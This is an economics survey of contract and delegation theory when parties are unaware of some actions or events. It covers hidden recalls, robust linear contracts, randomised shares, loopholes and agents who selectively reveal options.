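Most jobs involve more than one task, and a worker may have thought about some of them and not others. In standard models of this kind, economists can usually rank workers by how attractive they find stronger incentives, and the ranking is the same for every contract. The employer then has to distort only one group's contract to get each group to choose the contract meant for it. In *Multi-task agency with unawareness*, von Thadden and Zhao (2014) studied contracts that pay a fixed rate for each measured result and found that this ranking can break down when there are several tasks and some workers are unaware. Even workers who are aware of everything may then face incentives that are too strong or too weak.

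The results also change if workers have no money and the employer cannot pay them less than some minimum. Ostrizek studied this case with risk-neutral workers. In his example, a project worth 1 succeeds with probability e, effort costs the worker e³, the worker's outside option is worth 1/9, and the employer must pay at least 2/27. If everyone is aware, her best contract adds a bonus of 1/3 for success. Workers then choose e = 1/3, and she makes about 0.148 per worker. Each worker earns a rent of 1/27, for the same reason as the builder who could not pay a fine.

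An unaware worker whose default effort is 10/27, slightly more than 1/3, would also accept this contract, and the employer would make about 0.173 on him. She gains nothing by telling him about his choice, even if he is her only unaware worker. In von Thadden and Zhao's model she would normally tell such a small minority, because keeping them unaware means paying the aware workers a rent they would not otherwise earn, but in this example the aware workers earn a rent whether or not she tells him.

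Aware workers may also lose from having unaware colleagues. As the number of unaware workers in Ostrizek's example grows, the employer cuts the bonus, because paying it to unaware workers costs her money without affecting how hard they work. Aware workers then earn a smaller rent. Whether they benefit from their colleagues' unawareness therefore depends on why incentives are costly.

### A recall that the manager has not thought of

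In these models, the agent is unaware of something about his own choices. *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster 2012) studies an agent who understands his choices but is unaware of a possible event. In its example, a firm's owner is hiring a manager. One of the firm's products may harm customers, which could lead to a recall and heavy legal claims. A recall is less likely if the manager works hard. The owner is aware of all this, but the manager is not.

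If the owner keeps quiet about the possibility of a recall, she can promise the manager pay for every result he has in mind and nothing for any other. Because he overlooks the chance of a recall, he overestimates what the contract is worth, and she can hire him for less than his outside option. If she tells him, she loses this advantage, but she can openly cut his pay if a recall happens, which gives him a reason to prevent it. Whether a recall happens is extra evidence about his effort, so using it makes him cheaper to motivate and lets her rely less on other, noisier results.

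To compare the two policies, let p be the probability of a recall when the manager works hard. Let C₀ be the average pay needed to hire and motivate him if recalls did not exist, and C₁ the average pay needed if he knows about them. Silence costs the owner (1 − p)C₀, because she pays nothing after a recall, and disclosure costs her C₁. She therefore discloses if

C₀ − C₁ > p·C₀.

The left side is what she saves on incentives, and the right side is what she loses by compensating him for the recall risk.

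Auster illustrated this with a manager whose utility from pay is twice its square root. Working hard lowers his utility by 1, and his outside option is worth 5. The owner already has one noisy sign of his effort, an event with probability 0.65 if he works hard and 0.5 if he does not. C₀ is then about 11.5. Suppose the probability of a recall is 50 per cent if he neglects his job. If hard work reduces it to 10 per cent, silence costs the owner 10.4 and disclosure 9.1, so she tells him. If hard work reduces it only to 30 per cent, silence costs 8.1 and disclosure 9.8, so she keeps quiet. She switches from disclosure to silence when the probability of a recall under hard work rises above about 19 per cent. The 8.1 she pays in the second case is less than the 9 she would have to pay a fully aware manager whose effort she could observe.

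According to Auster, the contract reveals events that are unlikely but informative about effort. "Unlikely" means unlikely if the manager works hard. In the example, a recall becomes as likely as not if he neglects his job, so it is informative. An earthquake that wrecks the factory is equally rare whatever he does, so the owner gains nothing by mentioning it. If she could observe his effort directly, she would not mention the recall either.

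The two principals therefore stay silent for different reasons. Von Thadden and Zhao's employer wants to save on incentives, and her worker gets what he expects. Auster's owner wants to hire the manager more cheaply, even though silence makes him harder to motivate, and the manager gets less than he expects.

Auster's result depends on strong assumptions about what the owner can put in a contract. She must be able to pay the manager nothing after any event he had not foreseen, which Auster acknowledged may not be possible in practice. Every combination of events must also lead to a different financial result. If the owner can see only whether the firm succeeded or failed, telling the manager about another cause of failure may weaken his incentives, because he had been overestimating how much success depended on him.

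Competition makes it harder for firms to stay silent. If several firms want the manager, one of them can point out that the others would pay him nothing after a recall, and win him with a slightly better offer. Auster found that with competing firms, the manager is fully aware in the only symmetric equilibrium. Ostrizek found that competition can also lead employers to make workers aware of their effort, even when the workers' default effort was more productive than the effort the bonus induces. To rule out other outcomes, however, he had to assume that an employer who would earn the same either way prefers to hurt her rivals.

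### Offers that look too good

Chen and Zhao's professor, who took the special post and lost his housing, was in a similar position to Auster's manager. But as far as he knew, the post made no sense for the university, and this could have warned him. Chen and Zhao compared several ways in which an agent might respond to such an offer:

- In a subgame-perfect solution, the agent takes in whatever the contract mentions and accepts if, by his own calculation, it is at least as good as his outside option. He does not ask why the principal made the offer.
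- In a justifiable solution, he also works out which contract would be best for the principal, using only the actions he has in mind. If she has offered something else, he assumes that it is a trap and refuses.
- In a trap-filtered solution, he thinks that an offer he cannot explain is a trap with probability ρ and the principal's mistake with probability 1 − ρ.

With Z for the worst utility he could end up with and u_V(s) for the contract's value as he sees it, an agent of the last kind accepts an odd offer if

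ρZ + (1 − ρ)u_V(s) ≥ Ū.

If ρ is 0, he behaves as in the subgame-perfect solution, and if ρ is 1, as in the justifiable one.

If the professor does not ask about the university's motives, he accepts the special post and falls into the trap. If he insists on a justifiable offer, he refuses the special post, and the university, knowing this, offers him the ordinary one. In the trap-filtered solution, he believes that a share ρ of such offers are traps, so he weighs the special post's apparent value of 2 against a worst case of 0 and values it at 2(1 − ρ). He accepts if this is at least 1, the value of his outside option, so the trap works if ρ is at most one half. The model does not link his belief ρ to how often employers actually set traps.

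Emel Filiz-Ozbay's "Incorporating unawareness into contract theory" (2012), which circulated as a working paper from 2008, had introduced the requirement that a contract be justifiable. As Auster describes it, the model has an insurer who is aware of everything and a customer who is unaware of some of the risks. There is no hidden action. If the insurer mentions a new risk, the customer has to decide how likely it is. He can settle on almost any estimate, as long as it leaves the relative odds of the risks he already knew unchanged and does not imply that the insurer is selling at a loss. Mentioning a risk may therefore make him willing to pay more or less for insurance, depending on his estimate. Filiz-Ozbay also showed that enough competition between insurers makes customers fully aware, and Auster's result about competing firms builds on this argument.

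Suspicion does not always help the agent. Auster's manager would find nothing odd in his contract however carefully he examined it, because for every result he has in mind, it pays exactly what a sensible owner would offer if there were no recalls. Auster proved that the contract is justifiable under two mild conditions: from the manager's point of view, the owner must not expect to lose money, and hard work must be worth paying for. The professor can protect himself because the trap distorts the part of the deal he can see, whereas the owner's contract differs from a fair one only in what it pays after a recall, which the manager has not thought of.

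Von Thadden and Zhao's employer is an intermediate case. An unaware worker, who thinks his effort is fixed, can understand a flat wage but not a share of output, which would expose him to risk for no apparent purpose. If such workers refuse offers they cannot explain, the employer must either pay everyone a flat wage or tell everyone that effort is a choice. In the example with a default of 8, the flat wage brings her an average of 48 − 80λ, where λ is the share of aware workers. She therefore tells everyone once that share passes 29 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when unaware workers accept offers they cannot explain.

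People probably do not apply so strict a test. Von Thadden and Zhao thought it too demanding, because any model simplifies the contract and a person may reasonably accept an offer without understanding every reason for it. Ostrizek added that a worker who receives an odd offer can at most suspect that he has missed something, without knowing what. The worker may also find an innocent explanation, such as a menu of contracts meant for people with different abilities.

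### Paying to think

A person who suspects that he is unaware of something can investigate before he signs. In another version of their model, Chen and Zhao let the professor spend effort examining an offer that he cannot explain. He chooses the probability c of discovering a trap if there is one, and the effort lowers his payoff by c²/2. Discovering a trap raises his payoff from 0 to 1, because he can refuse the offer and take his outside option. The expected benefit is ρc, so he chooses c = ρ and looks harder when he thinks a trap is more likely.

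Because he can now back out, the professor is willing to consider the special post at higher levels of suspicion, up to ρ = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. But if he discovers the trap, he turns the post down and the university gets δ, which Chen and Zhao assume is negative. The university therefore sets the trap only if 2(1 − ρ) + ρδ is at least 1, the value of the ordinary post. If δ is −1, for example, ρ must be no more than 1/3. If ρ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the professor's ability to think prevents a trap that would otherwise have worked. The university offers him the ordinary post instead, so he doesn't have to do the thinking. If ρ is below 1/3, the university sets the trap and usually succeeds, because he puts little effort into looking for it.

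Jean Tirole had written about the cost of thinking in "Cognition and incomplete contracts" (2009). According to Chen and Zhao, the parties in Tirole's model know the structure of their situation, including the chance that they are missing something, which this report calls awareness of unawareness. Each side expects the other to act rationally, so nobody makes an offer that looks too good. The agent may still choose to think when the principal has not pointed out what he might be missing, because the principal's silence can be a reason for concern. In Chen and Zhao's model, the agent thinks only if the offer is odd.

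Auster's manager is offered a contract that looks normal, so an agent who investigates only odd offers would sign it without investigating. Someone like Tirole's agent, who knows that an ordinary-looking contract may leave something out, might ask what else could go wrong with the firm's products. He would spend effort on this even when there was nothing to find. von Thadden and Zhao used a simpler form of the idea. They supposed that a contract the workers cannot explain prompts a fraction δ of the unaware ones to think and become fully aware, which raises the share of aware workers from λ to λ + (1 − λ)δ. If δ is large, the employer does better by offering a contract that nobody will question, or by making every worker aware.

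### When the principal has the gap

In all these models the better-informed party writes the contract. The employer knows which actions her workers have missed, what they do by default and, on average, how many of them are aware. She can therefore compare her expected payoffs from silence and disclosure and choose the larger. An employer who is unaware of one of her workers' possible actions cannot make this comparison. Her contract also omits the action, but not by choice. Chen and Zhao do not analyze this case, but they note that one could extend their analysis to it along the lines of Zhao's 2008 paper.

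Default actions also apply to an unaware principal, since she too takes something for granted in each dimension she has missed. Suspicion applies only in part. If a builder bids 10 for a job that costs at least 20 by every method a homeowner knows, she can conclude, like the professor, that he has made a mistake or has a method she has not thought of. If she writes the contract and the builder accepts it, she learns much less. He would have signed for her bonus of 50 whether he meant to work carefully or take the shortcut, since either left him better off than refusing.

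Chen and Zhao's professor starts thinking because someone else's offer puzzles him. The principal also lacks this prompt, because her own contract makes sense to her. To look for gaps, she would have to be more like Tirole's agent and spend effort thinking about an arrangement that seems complete.

The case for leaving people unaware does not hold either when the unaware party is the owner. Von Thadden and Zhao's employer gains by keeping quiet without making any of her workers worse off, but the builder who keeps quiet about the wet concrete gains at the owner's expense, and she may lose far more than he gains. She would benefit from being told, but in these models only the party who writes the contract can inform the other. In later work on delegation, the better-informed agent can choose whether to tell the principal.

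## Pay that protects against actions nobody listed (2015 onward)

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, showed that a principal should pay the agent a fixed share of his output if she is aware of her own unawareness, like a homeowner who suspects that builders have tricks she has never heard of. Economists call this arrangement a linear contract because pay plotted against output is a straight line.

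### How a share of output gives a guarantee

In Carroll's model the principal knows a set A₀ of actions that the agent can take. The true set A contains all of these and may contain others, but she doesn't know which. The model leaves out what an action physically consists of. It records only the odds of each level of output and the cost to the agent, which cannot be negative. The agent knows his whole set and chooses what pays him best. The principal attaches no probabilities to the possible sets. She judges a contract w by the payoff it guarantees her in the worst case,

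V(w) = inf V(w | A) over all sets A that contain A₀,

and offers the contract with the highest guarantee, which makes it a robust contract.

Both parties are risk-neutral, and limited liability applies. Output cannot fall below zero, and the principal cares about the same output that determines the agent's pay. At least one known action must produce more than it costs.

Suppose she knows of one action, with expected output e and cost c, and offers a share α. The agent can then secure αe − c. If he does something else, it must leave him with at least that much, and because no action has a negative cost, his expected pay must also be at least αe − c. For every unit she pays him, she keeps (1 − α)/α units herself. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

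(1 − α)/α × (αe − c) = e + c − αe − c/α.

The sum of αe and c/α is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at α = √(c/e). With that share, her guarantee is

(√e − √c)².

If she knows of several actions, she does this calculation for each and uses the one with the largest √e − √c.

If a project's known action produces 100 and costs the agent 25, the best share is √(25/100), or one half. The agent can net 50 − 25 = 25 from the known action, so he will prefer another action only if it gives him expected pay of at least 25. Because they split the output equally, the principal also receives at least 25 in expectation. The table compares this share with others.

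| Agent's share | Principal's payoff if there are no unlisted actions | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 |

Unlisted actions can still reduce the principal's expected payoff, but not below the guarantee. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a recent survey, overstates Carroll's result when it says that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. Suppose the agent finds a free method with an expected output of 51. With a half share he nets 25.5 instead of 25, so he switches, and her payoff falls from 50 to 25.5. His share gives him a reason to raise output, but he bears the whole cost of his effort, so he will give up some output to avoid that cost.

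### The action that defeats a bonus

A principal who was sure she knew every action would offer a bonus for an output of 100 just above 25, the agent's cost of producing it. With a bonus of 26, the agent nets 1 and she keeps 74. But suppose the agent also has a careless method that costs him nothing and produces 100 only 4 per cent of the time, and otherwise nothing. His expected pay from it is 1.04, so he uses it, and her expected payoff falls to 0.04 × 74 = 2.96. He gives up almost nothing by abandoning the known action, because the bonus barely covers its cost. As the bonus approaches 25, he would switch to an even less reliable method, and her guaranteed payoff shrinks to zero.

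Raising a bonus can make it safer for the principal. If the known action always produces 100, a bonus of 50 for that output also guarantees the principal 25. Carroll proved that only linear contracts are best if every known action other than doing nothing can lead to every possible level of output.

Bonuses do worse when the known action is less predictable. Suppose it produces 50 or 150 with equal probability, and still costs 25. The best bonus for reaching 150 is about 86.6, from which the agent nets 18.3. A free method that reaches 150 slightly more than 21 per cent of the time, and otherwise produces nothing, suits him just as well and leaves the principal with 13.4. Carroll's proof shows how to improve such a contract:

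1. Plot expected pay against expected output for every conceivable action. With this bonus, the points fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (150, 0) and (150, 86.6).
2. The agent will take only actions with expected pay of at least 18.3. The worst of these for the principal lies on the sloping edge of the triangle.
3. Treat that edge as a new contract, which pays 57.7 per cent of output. It never pays less than the bonus did, and it pays something when output is 50, so the agent can now secure 32.7.
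4. The ratio of her payoff to his pay is the same as it was in the worst case under the bonus. Since he can secure more, her guarantee rises too, from 13.4 to about 24.

Choosing the best share then raises the guarantee to 25. The same steps work for any contract with a positive guarantee. The principal can drop any fixed payment on top of the share, because it does not affect what the agent does. Carroll also showed that a linear contract remains best with a participation constraint.

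### Where the guarantee fails

The result depends on limited liability. If the agent had money, the principal could sell him the project for 75 and keep that sum whatever he did next.

The guarantee also weakens if a harmful unlisted action could give the agent a private benefit of up to m. Carroll showed that this is equivalent to adding m to every cost, so the guarantee becomes (√e − √(c + m))². In the example, it falls from 25 to 9 if m is 24, and to zero if m is 75. Carroll therefore warned that the model does not suit cases in which the agent could steal all the output.

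Then there are losses. The builder who rushes the concrete does not just produce less; he damages the house. Suppose an unlisted action can reduce output to −L. Carroll noted that the theorem still holds if the principal pays a share of the amount by which output exceeds its lowest possible level, which here is y + L. Her guarantee is then

(√(e + L) − √c)² − L.

By not hiring anyone she would get zero, so the guarantee is worth having only if √(e + L) is greater than √c + √L. Squaring both sides gives

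e − c > 2√(Lc).

In the example this means 75 > 10√L, so L must be below 56.25. The guarantee is 15 if the worst possible loss is 21, 5 if it is 44, and −5 if it is 69. Once an unlisted action could lose her more than 56.25, no contract based on output guarantees her more than she would get by not hiring. The threshold is (e − c)²/4c, so it is much higher when the agent's cost of the known action is low. If that cost were 4 instead of 25, the threshold would be 576.

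The contract that achieves this pays the agent even when he produces nothing. If the loss could be 44, he receives 5/12 of y + 44, which is 18.3 when output y is zero. The principal pays him this so that causing a loss would reduce his pay. Suppose she instead gave him half of any profit and nothing after a loss. He would then earn 25.5 on average from a free gamble with a 5.1 per cent chance of making 1,000 and otherwise a loss of 44. That is more than the 25 he nets from the known action, so he would take the gamble, and she would lose about 16 on average.

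The guarantee also fails if the agent can inflate the measure of output. The worker who manipulated sales would do the same for a share of reported sales, because his employer pays for the refunds. In the numerical example, a free action that raises reported output to 100 with no real output would earn the agent 50 and cost the principal 50. If he can inflate reported output by at most 10, a half share guarantees her 15 instead of 25. An inflation of 25 removes the guarantee. *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) states the general requirement that pay be proportional to what the outcome is worth to the principal. For example, a homeowner would have to give the builder a share of the house's value, measured after enough time for cracks in the walls to appear.

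### Drawing the share at random

Carroll noticed that the principal could always get more than the guarantee if she learned the agent's true set of actions before writing the contract. He left open whether she could also get more by choosing her contract at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that she can whenever the best fixed contract gives the agent a positive share.

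The reason is that no single set of actions is as bad as possible for the principal at both a half share and a 40 per cent share. If the agent gets half the output, her worst case is a free action with an expected output of 50, which leaves her with 25. If he gets 40 per cent, it is a free action with an expected output of 37.5, which leaves her with 22.5. But an agent who has the first action available will not choose the second. If his share turns out to be 40 per cent, he will take the first action or another that pays him at least as well, and either way she gets at least 30.

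Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, then found the best random contract. Each contract the principal might draw is still linear, so the agent is only ever offered a share of output. If U₀(α) is what the agent can secure from the known actions with share α, her best guarantee is the highest value of

U₀(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

With e = 100 and c = 25, this comes to about 38.2, compared with 25 for a fixed share. She draws the share between zero and 62 per cent, with higher shares somewhat more likely. In about 30 per cent of draws the share is below a quarter, so the known action is not worth the agent's effort. In about 28 per cent he gets more than half.

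Randomising helps most when the project is barely worth doing. If the known action costs 81 instead of 25, a fixed share guarantees the principal 1, while a random share guarantees about 4.7. Kambhampati and colleagues proved that the ratio of the random guarantee to the fixed one has no upper limit. They also found that the principal would gain nothing by offering the agent a menu of contracts.

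The principal benefits from drawing the share at random only if the agent's options are settled before the draw. That is a reasonable assumption if his options depend on technology, which a lottery does not change. If an opponent could devise the agent's options after seeing the share, the guarantee would fall back to Carroll's. An agent who looks for tricks only after learning his share may be closer to this second case.

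### Teams and chains of command

Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, studied a principal who employs several agents. The agents all know what each of them can do, but the principal knows only some of the possible combinations of actions. They found that a robust contract must align the agents' interests with one another, which rules out tournaments and similar schemes. If one worker's pay rises when a colleague does badly, some action the principal doesn't know about may let him profit by hindering that colleague. When the team has to divide exactly what it produces, the best contract is profit-sharing.

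Under profit-sharing, each worker gets only part of what his own effort adds, so he is tempted to let the others do the work. Dai and Toikka's contracts do not eliminate this free-riding. The principal gets a positive guarantee only if the actions she knows about are productive enough.

The case for linear pay in teams assumes that workers can affect one another's results. In *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent Agents* (2024), Kambhampati considered a manager who knows that her workers are identical and produce independently, but does not know every action they can take. If she has to treat them alike, the contract that gives her the best worst-case payoff is no longer linear. The form of a principal's contract, as well as the size of the share, therefore depends on which possibilities she can rule out.

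Walton and Carroll asked more generally when linear contracts are best. Their principal deals with a counterparty, which may be one person or a whole firm, and two conditions are enough:

- Richness: if the counterparty might respond to a contract with some distribution of output, it might also respond with any other that has the same average output and earns it more.
- Responsiveness: suppose a new contract pays more for everything the counterparty might have done under the old one, and less for something it would not have done. It still will not do the latter.

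They tested these conditions on a chain in which the principal hires a supervisor, who hires a worker. A share of output is best for the principal if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, or if the supervisor may know more than the principal but suspects that there are further actions and guards against the worst case. If the supervisor knows no more than the principal does, responsiveness fails and a linear contract may not be best. So the homeowner can rely on the result if her general contractor knows everything his subcontractors can do, but not necessarily if he knows no more than she does.

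In *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023), Carroll and Bolte extended the argument to projects in which the principal also takes a hidden action. If the agent receives a quarter of the output and can secure 1,000 for himself, the principal can still expect at least 3,000.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Protection against unlisted actions is expensive. If the agent has only the known action, the half share gives the principal 50, while a bonus just above 25 would have given her almost 75. Suppose she could assign a probability q to the agent having an unlisted action, and that it would be the most damaging one for whichever contract she chose. The bonus would bring her about 75(1 − q) and the half share 50(1 − q) + 25q, so she should prefer the share only if q is more than one half. If unlisted actions could also cause a loss of 44, the threshold falls to about 42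 per cent. Few employers can be that sure that their staff have the most damaging action available to them.

One answer is to be a little less cautious. Reducing the share from 50 to 40 per cent lowers the guarantee by only 2.5 and brings in 10 more if there are no unlisted actions. Another is to use what the principal knows about the actions she has not thought of. In the basic model the worst action costs the agent nothing, however much it produces, which is hard to believe. Carroll showed that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows the least effort that any average output could require. If she also observes something else related to the cost, pay may depend on that too.

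Carroll also pointed out that the principal's guarantee is the same if she allows for just one action beyond the known ones. But that action must be free to take almost any form. The theorem no longer applies if she is sure that any action she has missed closely resembles those she knows.

A principal with records of past results can do better still. *Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2022) considers a principal who has seen what agents produced under several earlier contracts but does not know what else they could have done, or at what cost. Her best contract mixes those earlier contracts with one that gives the agent the entire output. If she has data on only one contract, she should keep it. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) similarly finds that when agents do not always choose what pays them best, the principal can make any contract robust by moving its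 payments towards her own rewards.

Computer scientists have found another reason to use linear contracts. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) assumes that the principal knows what each action costs and produces on average, but not how widely its results vary. A linear contract again gives the best guarantee. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents this result alongside Carroll's, but here the principal has a complete list of actions, so the contract protects her against unknown variation in their results rather than against unlisted actions. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that even in this setting, the worst-case shortfall of a linear contract, compared with the optimal one, grows in proportion to the number of actions.

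Carroll thought it more likely that employers settle for a rule that works reasonably well in many circumstances than that they really maximise a worst-case payoff. This might explain why simple shares and commissions are so common. He also warned economists against citing his theorem to justify the common practice of assuming that the principal knows every action and then restricting her to linear contracts. With full knowledge of the project in the example, the best share is 25 per cent, which just covers the agent's cost but gives the principal no protection against unlisted actions.

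### Suspecting a gap and having one

Carroll's principal is not unaware in the strict sense, because she considers every set of actions that contains the ones she knows, and she knows the full range of possible outputs. In effect she has thought of every action, described by its results and its cost, and is unsure only which ones the agent has. Like Maskin and Tirole's parties, she knows the possible consequences but not what would cause them. A homeowner who has never suspected a trick would not solve Carroll's problem and would simply offer the builder her bonus of 50.

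But the guarantee comes from the contract, whatever the signer's reasons for choosing it. An unsuspecting owner who pays a share of output because everyone in the trade does, or because her lawyer recommends it, has the same protection as Carroll's principal, provided that someone else chose the share sensibly and the measure of output captures everything she cares about. The second condition is harder to meet, because an owner who has never thought that walls might crack will not include their condition in the measure. The contract therefore does not protect her against consequences she has not foreseen, even though it covers unforeseen actions.

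### Rules written in the expectation of gaps

People who expect gaps in a contract often respond by writing a longer one. *Loopholes* (Chung and Fortnow, 2016) retells an urban legend among economists about a colleague who gave his builder an extremely detailed list of requirements and got a house with a leaking roof. The judge agreed that a leak would normally be unacceptable, but reasoned that a man who had listed so much and left out the roof must have decided he could live with a leak. Chung and Fortnow built a model in which the judge's reasoning makes sense.

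The paper's main example is the American Bill of Rights. James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1788 that listing rights was dangerous, because it would imply that the government could infringe any right not on the list. In the model, a legislator writes a law, and a judge applies it long after the legislator has died. There are many harmless actions and, with equal probability, either one or two harmful ones. Half of the cases that reach the judge involve a harmful action. The legislator has thought of one harmful action and knows there may be another.

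The judge must punish what the law forbids. Faced with an unlisted action, she can rule at once or study the case, which takes effort. Suppose that study leads her to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and that she dislikes the effort as much as a 15 per cent chance of error. The legislator can write either of two laws:

- If he bans the harmful action he knows, the judge infers that he had thought about the matter. The chance that an unlisted action is harmful is then at most one in five, so she allows it without study. If a second harmful action exists, it always escapes, and the legislator expects a wrong ruling in 12.5 per cent of cases.
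- If he writes only that unfair actions are illegal, the judge has nothing to go on. She studies every case and gets 10 per cent of them wrong.

The legislator therefore leaves out a ban that he could have written. Stating that the list is not exhaustive would not help, because a legislator who had thought of more would gladly say the same, so the judge could not infer from it how much this one had overlooked.

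The result requires an accurate judge. If study led her to the right answer less than 87.5 per cent of the time, the legislator would do better to name the action. It also requires that the legislator does not care how hard she has to work, and that judges may look beyond the wording of the law. Chung and Fortnow defended this last assumption with a Supreme Court case of 1892. A federal statute banned contracts to bring foreign workers into the country, with exceptions for actors, lecturers, singers and servants, but not for pastors. The Court still allowed a New York church to hire an English pastor. On a charitable reading, it concluded that the legislators had not thought of pastors.

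This is a reason for the homeowner to ask the builder for sound workmanship instead of listing forbidden shortcuts. But a general standard helps only if someone can find out afterwards what he did and has the skill to judge it. Otherwise, she must rely on pay based on results.

Even contracts between experts contain gaps. In 2016 the clothing company J Crew used a loophole in a complex debt contract to move $250 million of collateral beyond its lenders' reach, according to an abstract posted by Private Law Theory. In the simulation it describes, each generation of contracts combined terms from earlier ones that had performed well, and loopholes arose as a by-product of this learning from experience. If that is right, drafters who copy the clauses that worked last time will keep producing loopholes. In a similar simulation described on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), the contract is the "DNA" that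 governs how an agent collects investment opportunities on a board.

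## Limiting what the agent may do when the agent knows more options (2021 to 2025)

A principal can also steer an agent by limiting his choices instead of adjusting his pay. A company may pay its procurement manager a fixed salary and let him buy only from approved suppliers. A homeowner may leave the choice of heating system to her builder but tell him which systems she will accept. The list of actions the principal permits is called the delegation set. In 1980 Holmström set out the problem of choosing the best delegation set, and for the next forty years economists working on it assumed that the principal knew every option.

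In these models the owner can see which system the builder has installed, so she can enforce her list. But she doesn't know which system suits the house. The builder finds that out when he opens up the walls, after she has written the list.

### Why the owner sets a limit

Suppose that heating systems run from 0, the plainest, to 1, the most elaborate. The house needs a system somewhere on this scale, and before work begins every point is equally likely. The owner wants the system that the house needs. The builder wants one 0.2 higher, because an elaborate system impresses his next customers, and his fee is the same whatever he installs. Each of them suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the system they get and the one they wanted. (The numbers are invented.)

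If the owner picked a system herself, she would choose 0.5 and expect a loss of 0.083. If she left the choice to the builder, he would overshoot by at most 0.2, so she would lose at most 0.04. She therefore does better to let him choose, because his knowledge more than makes up for his bias.

She can do better still by setting a cap c and letting the builder install whatever he likes up to it. The cap binds whenever the house needs more than c − 0.2. The best cap equals the average need in those cases, (c − 0.2 + 1)/2, which gives c = 0.8. Her expected loss is then 0.029 and his is 0.021.

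### Permitted and forbidden lists

An owner who knows every system can write her cap by listing the systems up to 0.8 as permitted or by listing those above 0.8 as forbidden. The builder will do the same thing either way.

If she has never heard of some systems, a permitted list excludes them but a forbidden list allows them. Suppose she knows only the systems from 0 to 0.5. All of them are below her ideal cap, so she has nothing to forbid, and the builder can install anything under a forbidden list. Under a permitted list, he cannot install anything above 0.5 unless he tells her about other systems.

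In this example, the forbidden list is better for her if the builder tells her nothing. Her expected loss is 0.035, compared with 0.056 under the permitted list, which rules out good systems along with extravagant ones. The forbidden list does better here because the builder's wishes are never far from hers. Suppose he might also know of a system that he prefers to all the others but that would give her a loss of 1, perhaps because it leaks after a few years. If the chance of this is more than about 2 per cent, the permitted list is better.

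The type of list also affects whether the builder has a reason to tell her about systems she has missed. Under a forbidden list he can already use those systems, so telling her about one can only lead her to forbid it. Under a permitted list he has a reason to tell her, because he can't use a system until she has heard of it and approved it.

She might try to permit unfamiliar systems by description, for example "any system that heats the house to 20 degrees". But she doesn't know which unfamiliar systems fit the description, so she can't tell whether permitting them would help her.

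### Revealing the extremes and hiding the middle

A permitted list makes the builder speak, but he can still choose what to say. Auster and Pavoni (2023), in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, studied what he would choose. Their paper first circulated in 2021. In their model:

1. The agent reveals some of the actions that the principal has missed, and she understands them at once.
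2. She chooses a delegation set from the actions she now has in mind. She can permit only what she can name.
3. The agent learns the state, which here is what the house needs, and picks an action from the set.

The agent speaks before he learns the state, so the principal can infer nothing about the state from what he says. Neither pays the other, and the agent always accepts the job.

The table shows what happens in the heating example if the owner starts out knowing the systems up to 0.5.

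| What the builder reveals | What the owner permits | Her expected loss | His expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | up to 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.114 |
| everything | up to 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| only system 1 | up to 0.5, and 1 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| everything except 0.634 to 0.966 | up to 0.634, and 0.966 | 0.036 | 0.007 |

If the builder reveals only system 1, she permits it, although she would have forbidden it had she known about system 0.8. Without system 1, a house that needed 0.9 would get 0.5. With it, the builder sometimes installs 1 in a house that needs only 0.6, but her expected loss still falls from 0.056 to 0.045, and she has no way of knowing that it could have been 0.029.

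The best policy for him is to reveal both ends of the scale and hide a band around 0.8. Auster and Pavoni explained this by starting from full disclosure and hiding a very small band. If he hides the systems between 0.79 and 0.81, the owner permits 0.81 as the closest substitute for her ideal cap. He prefers 0.81 to 0.8 whenever the house needs more than about 0.6, which happens 40 per cent of the time. He gives up the systems just below 0.8, but this matters only when he would have chosen one of them, and then 0.79 or 0.81 is almost as good. His expected loss falls from 0.0213 to 0.0198. As he widens the band, he loses more from the missing options, and widening it beyond 0.634 and 0.966 would raise his expected loss.

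(The paper assumes that the agent's ideal action is always available. That fails here when the house needs more than 0.8, because no system is more elaborate than 1. It makes no difference to the table, since adding systems above 1 would not change what the builder reveals or what the owner permits in the last row.)

The hidden band extends about 0.83 times the bias on each side of the ideal cap, so a builder hides more when his tastes differ more from the owner's. He hides less from an owner who knows more. If she knows the systems up to 0.7, he can hide only those between 0.7 and 0.9, and the expected losses are 0.032 for her and 0.010 for him.

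Auster and Pavoni proved that the agent reveals every action if and only if the principal already knows of the cap she would choose with full awareness. In the example, that cap is system 0.8. If the owner has heard of it, she will permit nothing above it, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the systems below it and tells her everything. The proof requires that she prefer a delegation set without gaps, as she does here because losses are squared, the bias is constant and all states are equally likely. Knowing many plain systems therefore gives an owner little protection, and she would do better to know one good system near the upper limit of what she might accept.

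On this account, a procurement manager who likes expensive products would show his superiors the basic and luxury models but not the one in between. In a companion study, Auster and Pavoni asked about 1,400 customers of Italian investment firms what products they had been offered. Customers who knew less about investing reported being offered fewer products and saw them as more extreme. This fits the model, but the data are the customers' own reports, and a novice may find an ordinary product more extreme than an experienced investor would. Advisers may also have other reasons to offer beginners fewer products.

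### Would the owner not suspect something in between?

An owner who hears about systems 0.5 and 1 might well ask whether there is one at 0.75, just as people who see a cheap product and an expensive one often ask for something in the middle. If she asks after the builder has finished talking, and system 0.75 exists, she permits it and drops system 1. Her expected loss falls from 0.045 to 0.031. The builder's rises from 0.013 to 0.032, so he would have done better to reveal everything.

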